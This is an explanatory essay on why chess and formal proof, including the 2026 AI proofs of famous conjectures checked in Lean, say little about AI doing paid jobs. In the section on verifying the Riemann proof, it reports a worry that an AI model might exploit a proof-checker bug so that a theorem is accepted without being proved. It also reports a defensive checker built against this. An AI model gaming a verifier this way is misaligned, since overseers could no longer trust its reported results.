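# Chess and mathematical proof as benchmarks for AI work: which job features they share and which they lack

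## Chess, formal proof and paid work as tests of AI

Chess and mathematical proof are two of the oldest tests of artificial intelligence. Researchers use them as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. Outside the laboratory, people have long taken a machine's success at chess or mathematics as a sign of how soon machines will do ordinary paid work.

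On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on it as the moment when AI overtook them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". US unemployment that month was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The reasons researchers chose chess and proof as tests of AI help explain why machines that can do the hardest intellectual work have not taken over the easier kinds.

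### Chess

Chess is a game of perfect information, which means that each player always knows every move made so far. It also involves no chance once the players have settled who goes first. Card games and most real-life situations involve both hidden information and chance.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, noted that with best play every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. A computer could in principle find out which by following every line to its end, but there are too many lines to do this in practice, even though the rules of chess fit on a page or two. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about $10^{120}$. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more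 than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The problem is sharply defined, both in the permitted moves and in the goal, checkmate. It is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. People generally believe that good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. And the game's separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. None of these reasons likens chess to a job. Three concern how convenient chess is to study, and the other concerns the meaning of "thinking".

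Shannon conceded that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped to use it as a "wedge" for attacking more significant problems. He listed eight machines that might follow, including ones to route telephone calls, translate between languages, make strategic decisions in simplified military operations and orchestrate a melody. He thought similar methods could apply because all these problems deal in things other than numbers, call for something like judgement as well as trial and error, and have answers that range from better to worse instead of being simply right or wrong. Engineers who had solved chess would therefore have techniques to try on translation, which is a much weaker claim than that a machine that plays chess well would also translate well.

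Engineers needed almost half a century to build a computer that could beat the world chess champion. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a purpose-built IBM computer that examined around 200 million positions a second, won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Nine years later Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat Kasparov's successor Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2. Free programs now play far better than any human, and their developers measure them against one another.

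### Formal proof

A formal proof spells out every step, including those that a proof in a mathematics journal leaves for expert readers to fill in. It is written in a language so exact that a computer can check each step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The program that checks the proof is called a proof assistant. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. More than 700 people have contributed to its library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can build on.

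Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state in Lean:

```
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The first line names a proposition, which is something either true or false. The second line is the proposition that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if x and y are above zero and k is above 2, then $x^k + y^k$ does not equal $z^k$. The proof is a separate piece of code and can be vastly longer than this statement. Hales records that Anthropic's formal proof of this theorem, which AI generated in 11 days in 2026, came to 13 million lines. Before AI could do such work, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, had taken people about 20 work-years and half a million lines.

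The conditions on x and y are needed because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and without them $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ would make the proposition false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, includes a version without these conditions as a warning. Lean accepts that version as a well-formed statement, so the error would show up only when an attempt to prove it failed.

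*The IMO Grand Challenge* (Selsam, 2020) made a proposal, also based on Lean, that resembles Shannon's. It called for an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. The AI would receive each problem as a formal statement and would have to return a formal proof that a computer could check in about ten minutes. Its makers would have to fix the system before the organisers released the problems. It would have the same hours as the students and no internet access, but could use as much computing power as its makers liked.

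Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, listed the attractions under the heading "Extremely simple setting". The problems are formally specified, with "no vagueness or ambiguity". A machine can check the solutions, so the system does not have to imitate how people write. The problems also require little background knowledge. The slides add a steady supply of new problems, a definite mark of success and, as the most important point, a real chance of winning.

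Selsam's slides also reported a broad consensus that the challenge was "maybe even AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence. This guess turned out to be wrong, or at least too strong. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary prose, graded by human markers, and neither company had built a machine that could do everything a person can. The slides otherwise recommend the Olympiad because it lacks the vagueness and dependence on outside knowledge that complicate other problems. Inferring anything about jobs from the result requires a separate argument that the jobs resemble the Olympiad.

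### The mathematical results of 2026

AI moved from contest problems to research. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen were solved in 2026, all with AI. Four of the 2026 results illustrate the different ways mathematicians can check such work.

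In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid. The model found that some do. The company was trying out an unreleased model at the time, as OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) recounts, so an open research problem had in effect become a benchmark question. The check was the traditional one. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

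The Jacobian conjecture fell in July, and here almost anyone with some calculus can do the checking. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. If a certain measure of local stretching, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map can be undone in the neighbourhood of every point. The conjecture was that it can then be undone as a whole. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map that refutes it in three dimensions, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's model Fable:

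$$F(z_1,z_2,z_3)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+z_1z_2)^3z_3+z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2)\\ z_2+3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3+3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2)\\ 2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3\end{pmatrix}$$

A short calculation gives a determinant of −2 everywhere. Yet the three points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all land on $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so the landing point alone does not determine the starting point. Finding the map was harder than checking it. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

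On 6 October OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture along with hundreds of other results. Roughly stated, following Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the release took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by the company's ChatGPT Pro. The Unique Games proof came with a formal version in Lean, but many of the others did not. This difference matters because by 12 November OpenAI's authors had withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code.

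A formal proof, however, proves only the statement written in the code. By the same post's count, in about 38 of the 290 cases where OpenAI supplied Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI had not promised that the code would state every paper's main theorem. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the paper, and for some theorems the definitions behind that statement run to thousands of lines.

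This difficulty hardly arose with the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the primes, though they look irregular, never stray far from their expected distribution. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib well before there was a proof that the statement could be tailored to fit. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the day after the proof, certified it on four grounds. Experts had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's. Several separate programs had checked the exported proof step by step.

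The last precaution grew out of a concern about the kernel, the small trusted program that every Lean proof has to pass. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs in 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner had seen no model do so unasked, but wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks on university servers without an error, and did the same for a version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic staff and Claude posted on 25 November.

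All this checking measures whether a proof is valid, not whether anyone can learn from it. Pagel writes that no human has read the 17 million lines, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would fill more than 250,000 pages. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of its proofs so far. Explaining results is also part of a mathematician's job, and a test that checks only validity does not measure it.

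### Paid work

Paid work, the other side of the comparison, is often called "economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter made the phrase common by defining artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In research, the phrase in practice means tasks that an employer or client pays a person to do. Researchers value a task by the wages for the hours it takes or by the price of the contract. This definition excludes unpaid housework and care, however valuable they are to the people who receive them. Broad automation would mean AI doing most paid tasks across the whole economy, not just in a few fields.

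Economic value has little to do with difficulty. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had failed to find. Yates, who ranks the achievement as highly as anyone does, grants that it will not change many people's lives or immediately produce new technology. Driving a delivery van is easy by comparison, but businesses pay for an enormous amount of it.

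Whether AI can do a task is also a separate question from whether it will replace the person who does it now. Researchers can test ability by giving a system the task and asking people in the trade to judge the result. Replacement also depends on what the system costs, who is responsible for its mistakes, what the law requires, whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper, and what else the job involves. An accountant whose software prepares tax returns, for example, may still have to question clients and sign the returns. The unemployment rate tracks replacement only loosely, because a worker who loses one job and finds another no longer counts as unemployed, and it does not measure how many tasks AI can do.

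## Which features of a job chess and proof share, and which they lack

Chess and proof differ from most jobs in many ways, but only some of the differences affect how well a machine can do the work. People in several fields have tried to identify these. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first programs for both chess and proof, doubted that ordinary problems were as different from chess and proof as they looked.

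### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

A well-structured problem has a stated goal, a known set of permitted steps and a definite test for a solution. In an ill-structured problem, the solver has to work out at least one of these along the way. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought a formal definition impossible and instead listed six conditions that people had proposed. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets them:

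1. There is a definite test for a solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. A fixed vocabulary, which Simon calls a problem space, can describe the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The same vocabulary covers every permitted step, and every other step that the solver might consider.
4. It also covers anything that the solver could learn about the problem.
5. If the solver has to act on the outside world, its picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
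6. All this takes a practicable amount of computation.

Proving a theorem in formal logic meets two requirements of a well-structured problem, because a proof checker can test the result and the solver has no outside world to predict. But nobody can list in advance what the solver will find useful. A person looking for a proof may work backwards from statements that nobody has proved yet, borrow the plan of a similar proof, or step outside the logical system and reason about it. Simon pointed out that some programs could already do such things, but a problem is not well structured in the strict sense if the solver can bring in ideas from outside the original description. He thought that what people call ingenuity generally consists of bringing in such ideas.

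Finding a proof can require an idea that the rules of the problem don't mention, as a domino puzzle in Roitblat (2025), *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, shows. A chequered board has 64 squares, which 32 dominoes can cover at two squares each. The puzzle removes two diagonally opposite corners and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A solver could try arrangements one by one without considering colour, but even the full board has more than 12 million. Once the solver thinks of colour, the proof is short. Every domino covers one light square and one dark one, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other and cannot be covered. Roitblat argued that AI models could repeat such insights from published work but could not solve a problem of this kind that nobody had solved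 before. AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 have made that claim out of date.

The best move in chess exists in principle, but no machine can calculate it in most positions, so a program relies on a formula that estimates how good each position is. The move with the highest estimate may still lose. The opponent's replies also give the player new information, and a player cannot take back a move on the real board as one can in analysis. Simon concluded in 1973 that chess is well structured "in the small", while a player considers a single move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game, because the player has to keep redefining the problem. Programs have become far stronger since then, but they still rely on estimates.

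He put the design of a house near the ill-structured end of the range. The client gives the architect a few wishes and a budget. Nobody can list all the structures and materials an architect might consider, and his own list ranged from reinforced concrete to camel hides. The drawings also aren't enough to fully predict how the building will turn out. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

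Simon argued that if even chess is ill structured over a whole game, then chess programs had been handling ill structure for years without anyone noticing. An architect also works on one fairly well-structured piece at a time, recalling new requirements as they become relevant. Simon therefore saw no reason why AI would need a new kind of method for such work, rather than much more knowledge and better ways of finding and using the relevant parts. Four decades later, Reed's *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (2016) compared puzzles, classroom problems and design problems, and supported Simon's claim that the same principles apply to all of them, though they apply differently as the structure weakens.

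This is a serious argument for treating chess and proof as relevant to jobs, but it concerns kinds of method and includes no estimate of how much more work ill-structured problems will take. Even if they require no new kind of method in principle, a system that can handle them could arrive fifty years after one that handles well-structured problems.

### Other classifications

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, rejected the idea that intelligent activities lie on a continuum. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he divided them into four areas, and *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) kept the division. The first area is rote learning. The second is "simple-formal" activities, such as noughts and crosses, which have explicit rules and a manageable number of possibilities. The third is "complex-formal" activities, which have explicit rules but too many possibilities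 to work through. These include chess and proving theorems for which no mechanical procedure exists. The fourth is "nonformal" activities, including riddles, translation and most of everyday life, where meaning depends on a situation that nobody has spelled out. A knife means one thing in a kitchen and another in a fight, while a bishop's value depends only on the rest of the board. Dreyfus complained that researchers who had succeeded at formal tasks had an "unfounded expectation of success" at nonformal ones.

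Dreyfus's division was a poor forecast. He cited the failure of programs to become chess champion or prove any interesting theorem as evidence of trouble, but programs have since done both. He also put translation in the area where he thought no kind of program would work, and AI models now routinely translate ordinary prose. His main target was programs that apply explicit rules to stored facts, while current models learn from examples, which is how he thought people acquire nonformal skills. His description of chess and proof as activities that do not depend on anything outside themselves still holds.

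Writers have placed chess on both sides of the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), Savage limited his theory of rational choice to small worlds. Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son Sam quotes him as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic, or play chess, by working everything out in advance. Yet Gigerenzer's *Psychological AI* (2023), which builds on Savage's distinction, gives chess as a typical stable, well-defined case. Gigerenzer's "stable-world principle" holds that complex algorithms work best where the situation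 is well defined, conditions do not change and data are plentiful.

The two uses of chess are compatible, because a planner cannot work through every possibility in either a chess game or a picnic, but for different reasons. The rules of chess determine everything that can happen on the board, so the possibilities form a complete list that is too long to read. More computing power helps a machine get further down that list. A picnic has no complete list, and more computing power does not by itself reveal that a wasps' nest has appeared beside the lake.

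Gigerenzer uses Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated how many doctor visits were due to flu, to show how changing conditions make learning harder. Google's engineers searched 50 million queries for patterns and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. It had learned that flu is a winter illness, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. After the engineers enlarged it, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. From 2007 to 2015 its average error was 20%, against 9% for a simple rule that repeated the latest week's figure. This result concerns one system, long retired, and a very short horizon. In a later comparison that Gigerenzer also reports, a neural network beat the simple rule at forecasts three to four weeks ahead, so learning can still work when conditions change.

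*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015), by the psychologist Robin Hogarth and two colleagues, distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the one in which they use it. The environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they do not. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes Hogarth's example of a kind domain, weather forecasting, where the next day's weather shows whether the forecaster was right. Chess and formal proof are kinder still, though not necessarily easy, because the rules are exactly the same in training and in use. Much of management is wicked. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* (2026) gives the example of choosing young athletes. Athletes who are picked receive coaching and funding, while those who are rejected often lose the chance to show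 what they could do, so the selectors learn little about their mistakes. Anyone who hires one of two applicants has the same difficulty.

In *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave eight criteria for a task that suits machine learning. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, and large sets of digital examples should exist or be possible to create. It should have clear goals and clear feedback. It should not require long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge or common sense, a detailed explanation of each decision, or special physical skill. Some error should be acceptable, with no need for provably correct answers. What the system has to learn should not change quickly.

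Chess easily passes this test. Proof fails it, because a proof is a long chain of reasoning that often draws on varied background knowledge and has to be provably correct. Yet nine years later AI was proving famous conjectures. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list was reasonable for the technology of 2017, which mostly learned from examples with known answers, but the later proofs show that a feature that puts a task beyond one generation of systems may not matter to the next. Part of the explanation is that formal proof does tolerate errors during the search for a proof, though not in the finished proof, because the proof assistant rejects every failed attempt, however many there are.

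### Five tasks compared

The table below applies these ideas to five tasks. Two are playing a game of chess under tournament rules and proving a formally stated theorem in Lean. In the other three, a programmer has to repair faulty code so that it passes a supplied suite of automatic tests, an accountant prepares a small business's tax return, and a café owner has to keep the café in business for a year. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and several need justification.

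| Feature | Chess game | Given theorem | Bug fix with a test suite | Tax return | Running a café |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit goal | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| All relevant facts available | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Cheap check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Free retries | Between games | Yes | Yes | Until filing | No |
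| Stable conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within a tax year | No |
| Dependence on other people | Only the opponent | No | A little | Yes | Yes |
| An opponent | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Long chains in which one error is fatal | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| A vast search | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Judgement about what is promising | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes |

The goal of the bug fix is only partly explicit because the tests stand in for what users want. The tests are easy to run, but code can pass all of them and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include. A careless or dishonest programmer can also write code that recognises the test cases and handles only those. Some of the relevant facts may be known only to whoever wrote the program, which is why that entry is "mostly".

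The café has no explicit goal in this sense. Its owner wants to make a living, but may also want Sundays off, loyal staff and a room full of regulars, and has to decide how much of one to give up for another. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025) calls tasks like this "unstructured", because the answer depends on individual preferences and no single answer suits everyone. The café also counts as lacking fixed rules, because hygiene and employment law forbid certain things but, unlike the rules of chess, do not supply a list of moves.

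Tax preparation falls in between. The law defines a correct return, so the goal is explicit even when nobody is sure whether a particular return meets it. The arithmetic is exact, but the categories are less so, and an accountant may have to decide whether an expense was reasonable or how much of a car's use was for business. IEEE Spectrum's *For Better AI, Turn Up the Contrast on Reality* (2019) compares such cases to American football, where "catch" is a fuzzy idea until a referee rules on it. Courts make similar rulings on words like "reasonable", but the accountant has to complete the return before any such ruling, using facts that only the client can supply. Software finds an addition error at once, but a plausible expense in the wrong category may be found only in an audit, if at all.

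A machine can play a million practice games of chess at little cost, but it cannot take back a move in the game that counts. A café owner has no practice runs and cannot take back a decision either. An owner who raises prices and loses customers cannot rerun the same month at the old prices to see whether the increase drove them away.

In the row on fatal errors, by contrast, most jobs are easier. Lean rejects a proof if a single line among millions is faulty, while a café can burn a tray of croissants every week and stay in business. Some café mistakes, such as an undeclared nut in a cake, are worse than any in a proof, but they do not usually come at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

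The entries for judgement are the most open to dispute. People who play chess well or prove theorems need a sense of which lines are worth pursuing, and so does anyone deciding whether a café should serve lunch. A machine's success at chess does not show that it has the same sense, because, as Roitblat warns, a solved problem does not reveal how the solver solved it. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation" (quoted by Gigerenzer). Even so, chess experts had tuned the formula Deep Blue used to judge positions, so it had some judgement, which came from people. Later programs such as Leela Chess Zero acquired theirs without any human chess knowledge. The "yes" for chess is therefore fair if it means that the task rewards such judgement, not that every machine that wins has much of it.

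Adding up the entries would be a mistake, because a single "no" can matter more than all the others. If the client never mentions a second source of income, no amount of skill will make the tax return correct. The table is more useful for explaining why chess and proof impress people. Both require long chains of steps, vast searches and judgement, which humans find hard, so people take success at them as a sign of great general ability. Preparing a tax return requires little of any of these. It is hard to hand over to a machine because of features higher up the table, where chess and proof are about as easy as a task can be.

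### How chess and proof differ from each other

Chess has an opponent and a clock, and mathematical proof has neither. The opponent looks for the weakest point in every plan, and a player who runs out of time can lose from a winning position. Mathematicians can work on a problem without a time limit, and the Riemann hypothesis has remained unproved for 167 years.

Proof is more open-ended than chess. A chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, while someone proving a theorem can introduce any definition, aim for any intermediate result, or use anything in Mathlib and the much larger literature outside it. A mathematician who commented on Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from about early 2025, gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Its known proof uses modular forms, étale cohomology and many other ideas that did not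 exist in Fermat's time. The commenter was also annoyed that people assume a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not need judgement, learning or the management of complexity. A human who found one would certainly have shown all three. The commenter allowed that a machine might manage with something closer to brute force, as in chess, but thought that chess lacked the deep structure of mathematics.

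Chess and proof therefore resemble different kinds of work. Proof is closer to engineering or scientific research, because its moves are unlimited and it depends on what others have already found out. Chess is closer to bidding, bargaining and litigation, where somebody else gains from your mistakes. The likeness is limited, because a chess opponent can only make legal moves. Second Thoughts lists being cheated among the hazards for an AI that tries to run a business. Success at chess or proof does not prepare an AI for a supplier who lies about a delivery.

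### Work that lies close to proof

Engineers who verify hardware are the clearest case of people paid for work very like proving a given theorem. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Engineers instead describe the circuit and the rules of arithmetic in a formal language, and prove that the circuit obeys the rules for every input. A missed error can be expensive. Intel took a $475 million charge, largely to replace chips, after users found a fault in the Pentium's division circuit in 1994.

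Parts of cryptography are similar to chess and proof. A cryptographer may prove that a program computes exactly the function that a standard prescribes, or that anyone able to break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Programmers who optimise code also come close. They look for a faster program that gives the same outputs as the old one. They can time the new program, test its outputs or sometimes prove that they match, and they lose almost nothing by discarding a failed attempt.

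The analogy is fair in these cases because the customer wants the formal object itself. For a division circuit, the engineer delivers a theorem, whereas a game about running a café would only be a simplified model of the job. The table's entries for a given theorem apply almost unchanged, including those for long chains and vast searches, so a system that gets better at proof should get better at this work too.

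It will not necessarily get better at deciding what to prove. An engineer can correctly verify a circuit against the wrong description, just as some of OpenAI's Lean files proved something other than the paper's main theorem. Simon's condition about the outside world also applies. A proof about a chip assumes that the physical chip behaves like its description, and a proof about a cryptographic scheme usually assumes that the attacker sees only certain things. Such a proof does not cover an attacker who times the computation or phones an employee and asks for the password.

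### Cutting a job into pieces

If verifying a chip is so much like proof, perhaps any job would be once it was divided into small enough tasks. A café owner has to draw up a staff rota, order milk and set prices. Each task looks like a puzzle with a definite answer, so a machine that can solve them all might seem able to do the job.

Simon examined a much larger example, Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the Royal Navy designed a battleship. The naval staff first specified the speed, guns and armour they wanted. Naval constructors drew the ship's approximate shape, the engineers placed the engines and funnels, the ordnance department placed the guns and magazines, and specialists in torpedoes, electrical equipment, signals and navigation followed. About fourteen departments took part. Simon was struck by how well structured each department's task appeared, but the process as a whole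 met none of his six conditions.

Most of the difficulty was in joining the departments' work. Near the end, their requirements generally turned out to overlap and the ship could not satisfy them all, so the officers met to agree on the least harmful compromises. Architects have the same trouble on a smaller scale. A decision about one part of a house can undo an earlier decision about another without the architect noticing. The order of work matters too, since starting with the façade leads to a different house than starting with the floor plan.

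Dividing a job well is no easier. A good division leaves pieces that hardly affect one another, but finding it requires knowing how the pieces interact, which may be much of what makes the job hard. The café's rota, milk order and prices are three separate puzzles only while the menu stays the same. If the café starts serving hot lunches, the rota needs a cook, milk competes with vegetables for fridge space, and prices depend on how long people stay at the tables.

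Second Thoughts gives a more everyday example, a parent planning a child's summer. Once somebody has written down the dates, ages, distances and friends' plans, choosing the camps is a search problem, which computers are good at solving. Before then, the parent has to work out what to ask, whom to follow up with and which facts to check instead of assuming. Roitblat criticizes AI's successes more generally on these grounds. People turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one and the machine solves the new problem, but its solution may not solve the original one.

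Simon had earlier given a good reply with Allen Newell. If all the real work lay in giving a problem its structure, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. People do find the later ones hard, so solving a structured problem must take some real work too. The reply also suggests that the cutting strategy should succeed where one division can be reused many times. Governments have already cut the tax return into numbered boxes with a rule for each, and millions of people can use the same division every year, so the work of making it is tiny per return. A café's problems change too often for its owner to reuse one division much, and a battleship is close to a single case.

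A machine might still be able to divide a job and combine the results itself, and Simon expected that one could. Proof offers some evidence for this, because a long proof is also a job in pieces. Mathematicians divide a theorem into lemmas, smaller results that together imply it, and AI now does this across millions of lines. But Lean checks both the lemmas and whether they imply the theorem, whereas the Navy had to hold a meeting to check whether its pieces fit together. If the lemmas do not imply the theorem, the proof fails at once and the system can try another division.

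## Problems that can be stated with little information

Lean can check whether lemmas imply a theorem because the code contains all the relevant information. The Navy's officers had to meet partly because each department knew things that the others did not. A solver can fail because it lacks facts, or because it cannot work out what follows from the facts it has. Algorithmic information theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, gives a fairly exact way to distinguish these two kinds of failure.

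### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. The object can be anything a computer can store as bits (zeros and ones). A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code prints them all. The first million digits of π look patternless, but they also have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole record.

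Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ is a program for it and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. The conditional complexity $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. Switching to another general-purpose computer changes $K(x\mid y)$ by at most a constant, because any such computer can simulate any other.

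Suppose that $y$ is a chess position. A program can follow every line of play to its end, work backwards from the results and print the best move, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally good. Every line does end, because the current rules declare a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The same program works for every position, so if its length is $c$, then

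$$K(\text{best move}\mid\text{position})\le c$$

A similar program works for formal proof. It generates every string of symbols, starting with the shortest and going in alphabetical order within each length, and runs the proof assistant on each one. It stops at the first string that proves the statement, or runs forever if no proof exists. If a proof does exist, the complexity of the first one, given the statement, is therefore also at most a constant.

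Both programs would take far too long to run on a hard problem. But neither contains any facts about the particular position or theorem, so anyone with the statement, the rules and enough time has everything the answer depends on.

The inequality shows very little about a single chess move, because five bits are enough to pick out any of the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position, and the program is much longer than that. The result is interesting because one short program could in principle print the best move for every legal position, a table with more than $10^{44}$ entries.

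### Short descriptions and long computations

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it hardly distinguishes a million zeros from a million digits of π. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett recommends measuring logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. The zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest description is little more than the record itself, which a computer only has to copy out. The second million digits of π may be deep, since the only known short programs have to calculate them, but nobody has proved that no short program can produce them faster. A program that contained the digits would be fast but far from the shortest.

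Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) extends the idea to pairs of objects. One object is deep relative to another if every near-shortest program for computing the first from the second is slow. Presumably, the full table of best moves is deep relative to the rules of chess, and many long proofs are deep relative to their theorems. Confirming this would require ruling out every faster program of similar length, which is extremely hard. Bennett also calls an input "ambitious" if it starts a long computation that eventually ends. A provable conjecture can be an ambitious input to a program that searches for proofs.

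Whether White has a winning strategy in chess depends so little on facts about the world that a single moving particle could, in principle, determine the answer. Bennett points out that someone could start the particle moving in a suitably complicated box so that it would enter a certain region if and only if White has a winning strategy. The builder would need to know the rules of chess, but not who wins.

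### How short the statements are

Programmers compete to write the smallest possible chess program, and the sizes of their programs give an upper limit on the information in the rules. The *Super Micro Chess Engine* has about 750 characters of source code and handles castling, en passant captures and promotion to any piece. Silver's *The world's smallest chess engines* (2015) lists two other programs that play by all the rules, one of 1,251 bytes and one of 1,433 characters.

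The length of a program's source code understates the information needed to run it, because it doesn't count the compiler or interpreter. *Toledo Atomchess Game* presents a machine-code version that avoids most of this problem. It takes 779 bytes, or about 6,200 bits, although it can promote a pawn only to a queen. All these programs also choose moves, so the rules alone should need less space.

A chess position adds very little information to the statement of a problem. John Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* describes how he estimated the number of legal positions, meaning those that can arise in a game. He drew positions at random from a larger set and, with help from other programmers, found either a game that leads to each position or a proof that no game does. Of the first million, 56,011 were legal. His resulting estimate, given in a discussion called *On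 the number of chess positions*, is $(4.79\pm0.04)\times10^{44}$, with 95% confidence. Since $\log_2(4.8\times10^{44})\approx148.4$, 149 bits (less than 19 bytes) are enough to give every legal position its own number. A complete statement would also need some of the game's history, because repeating a position can lead to a draw.

The Riemann hypothesis also has a very short statement. In Mathlib it is:

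```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

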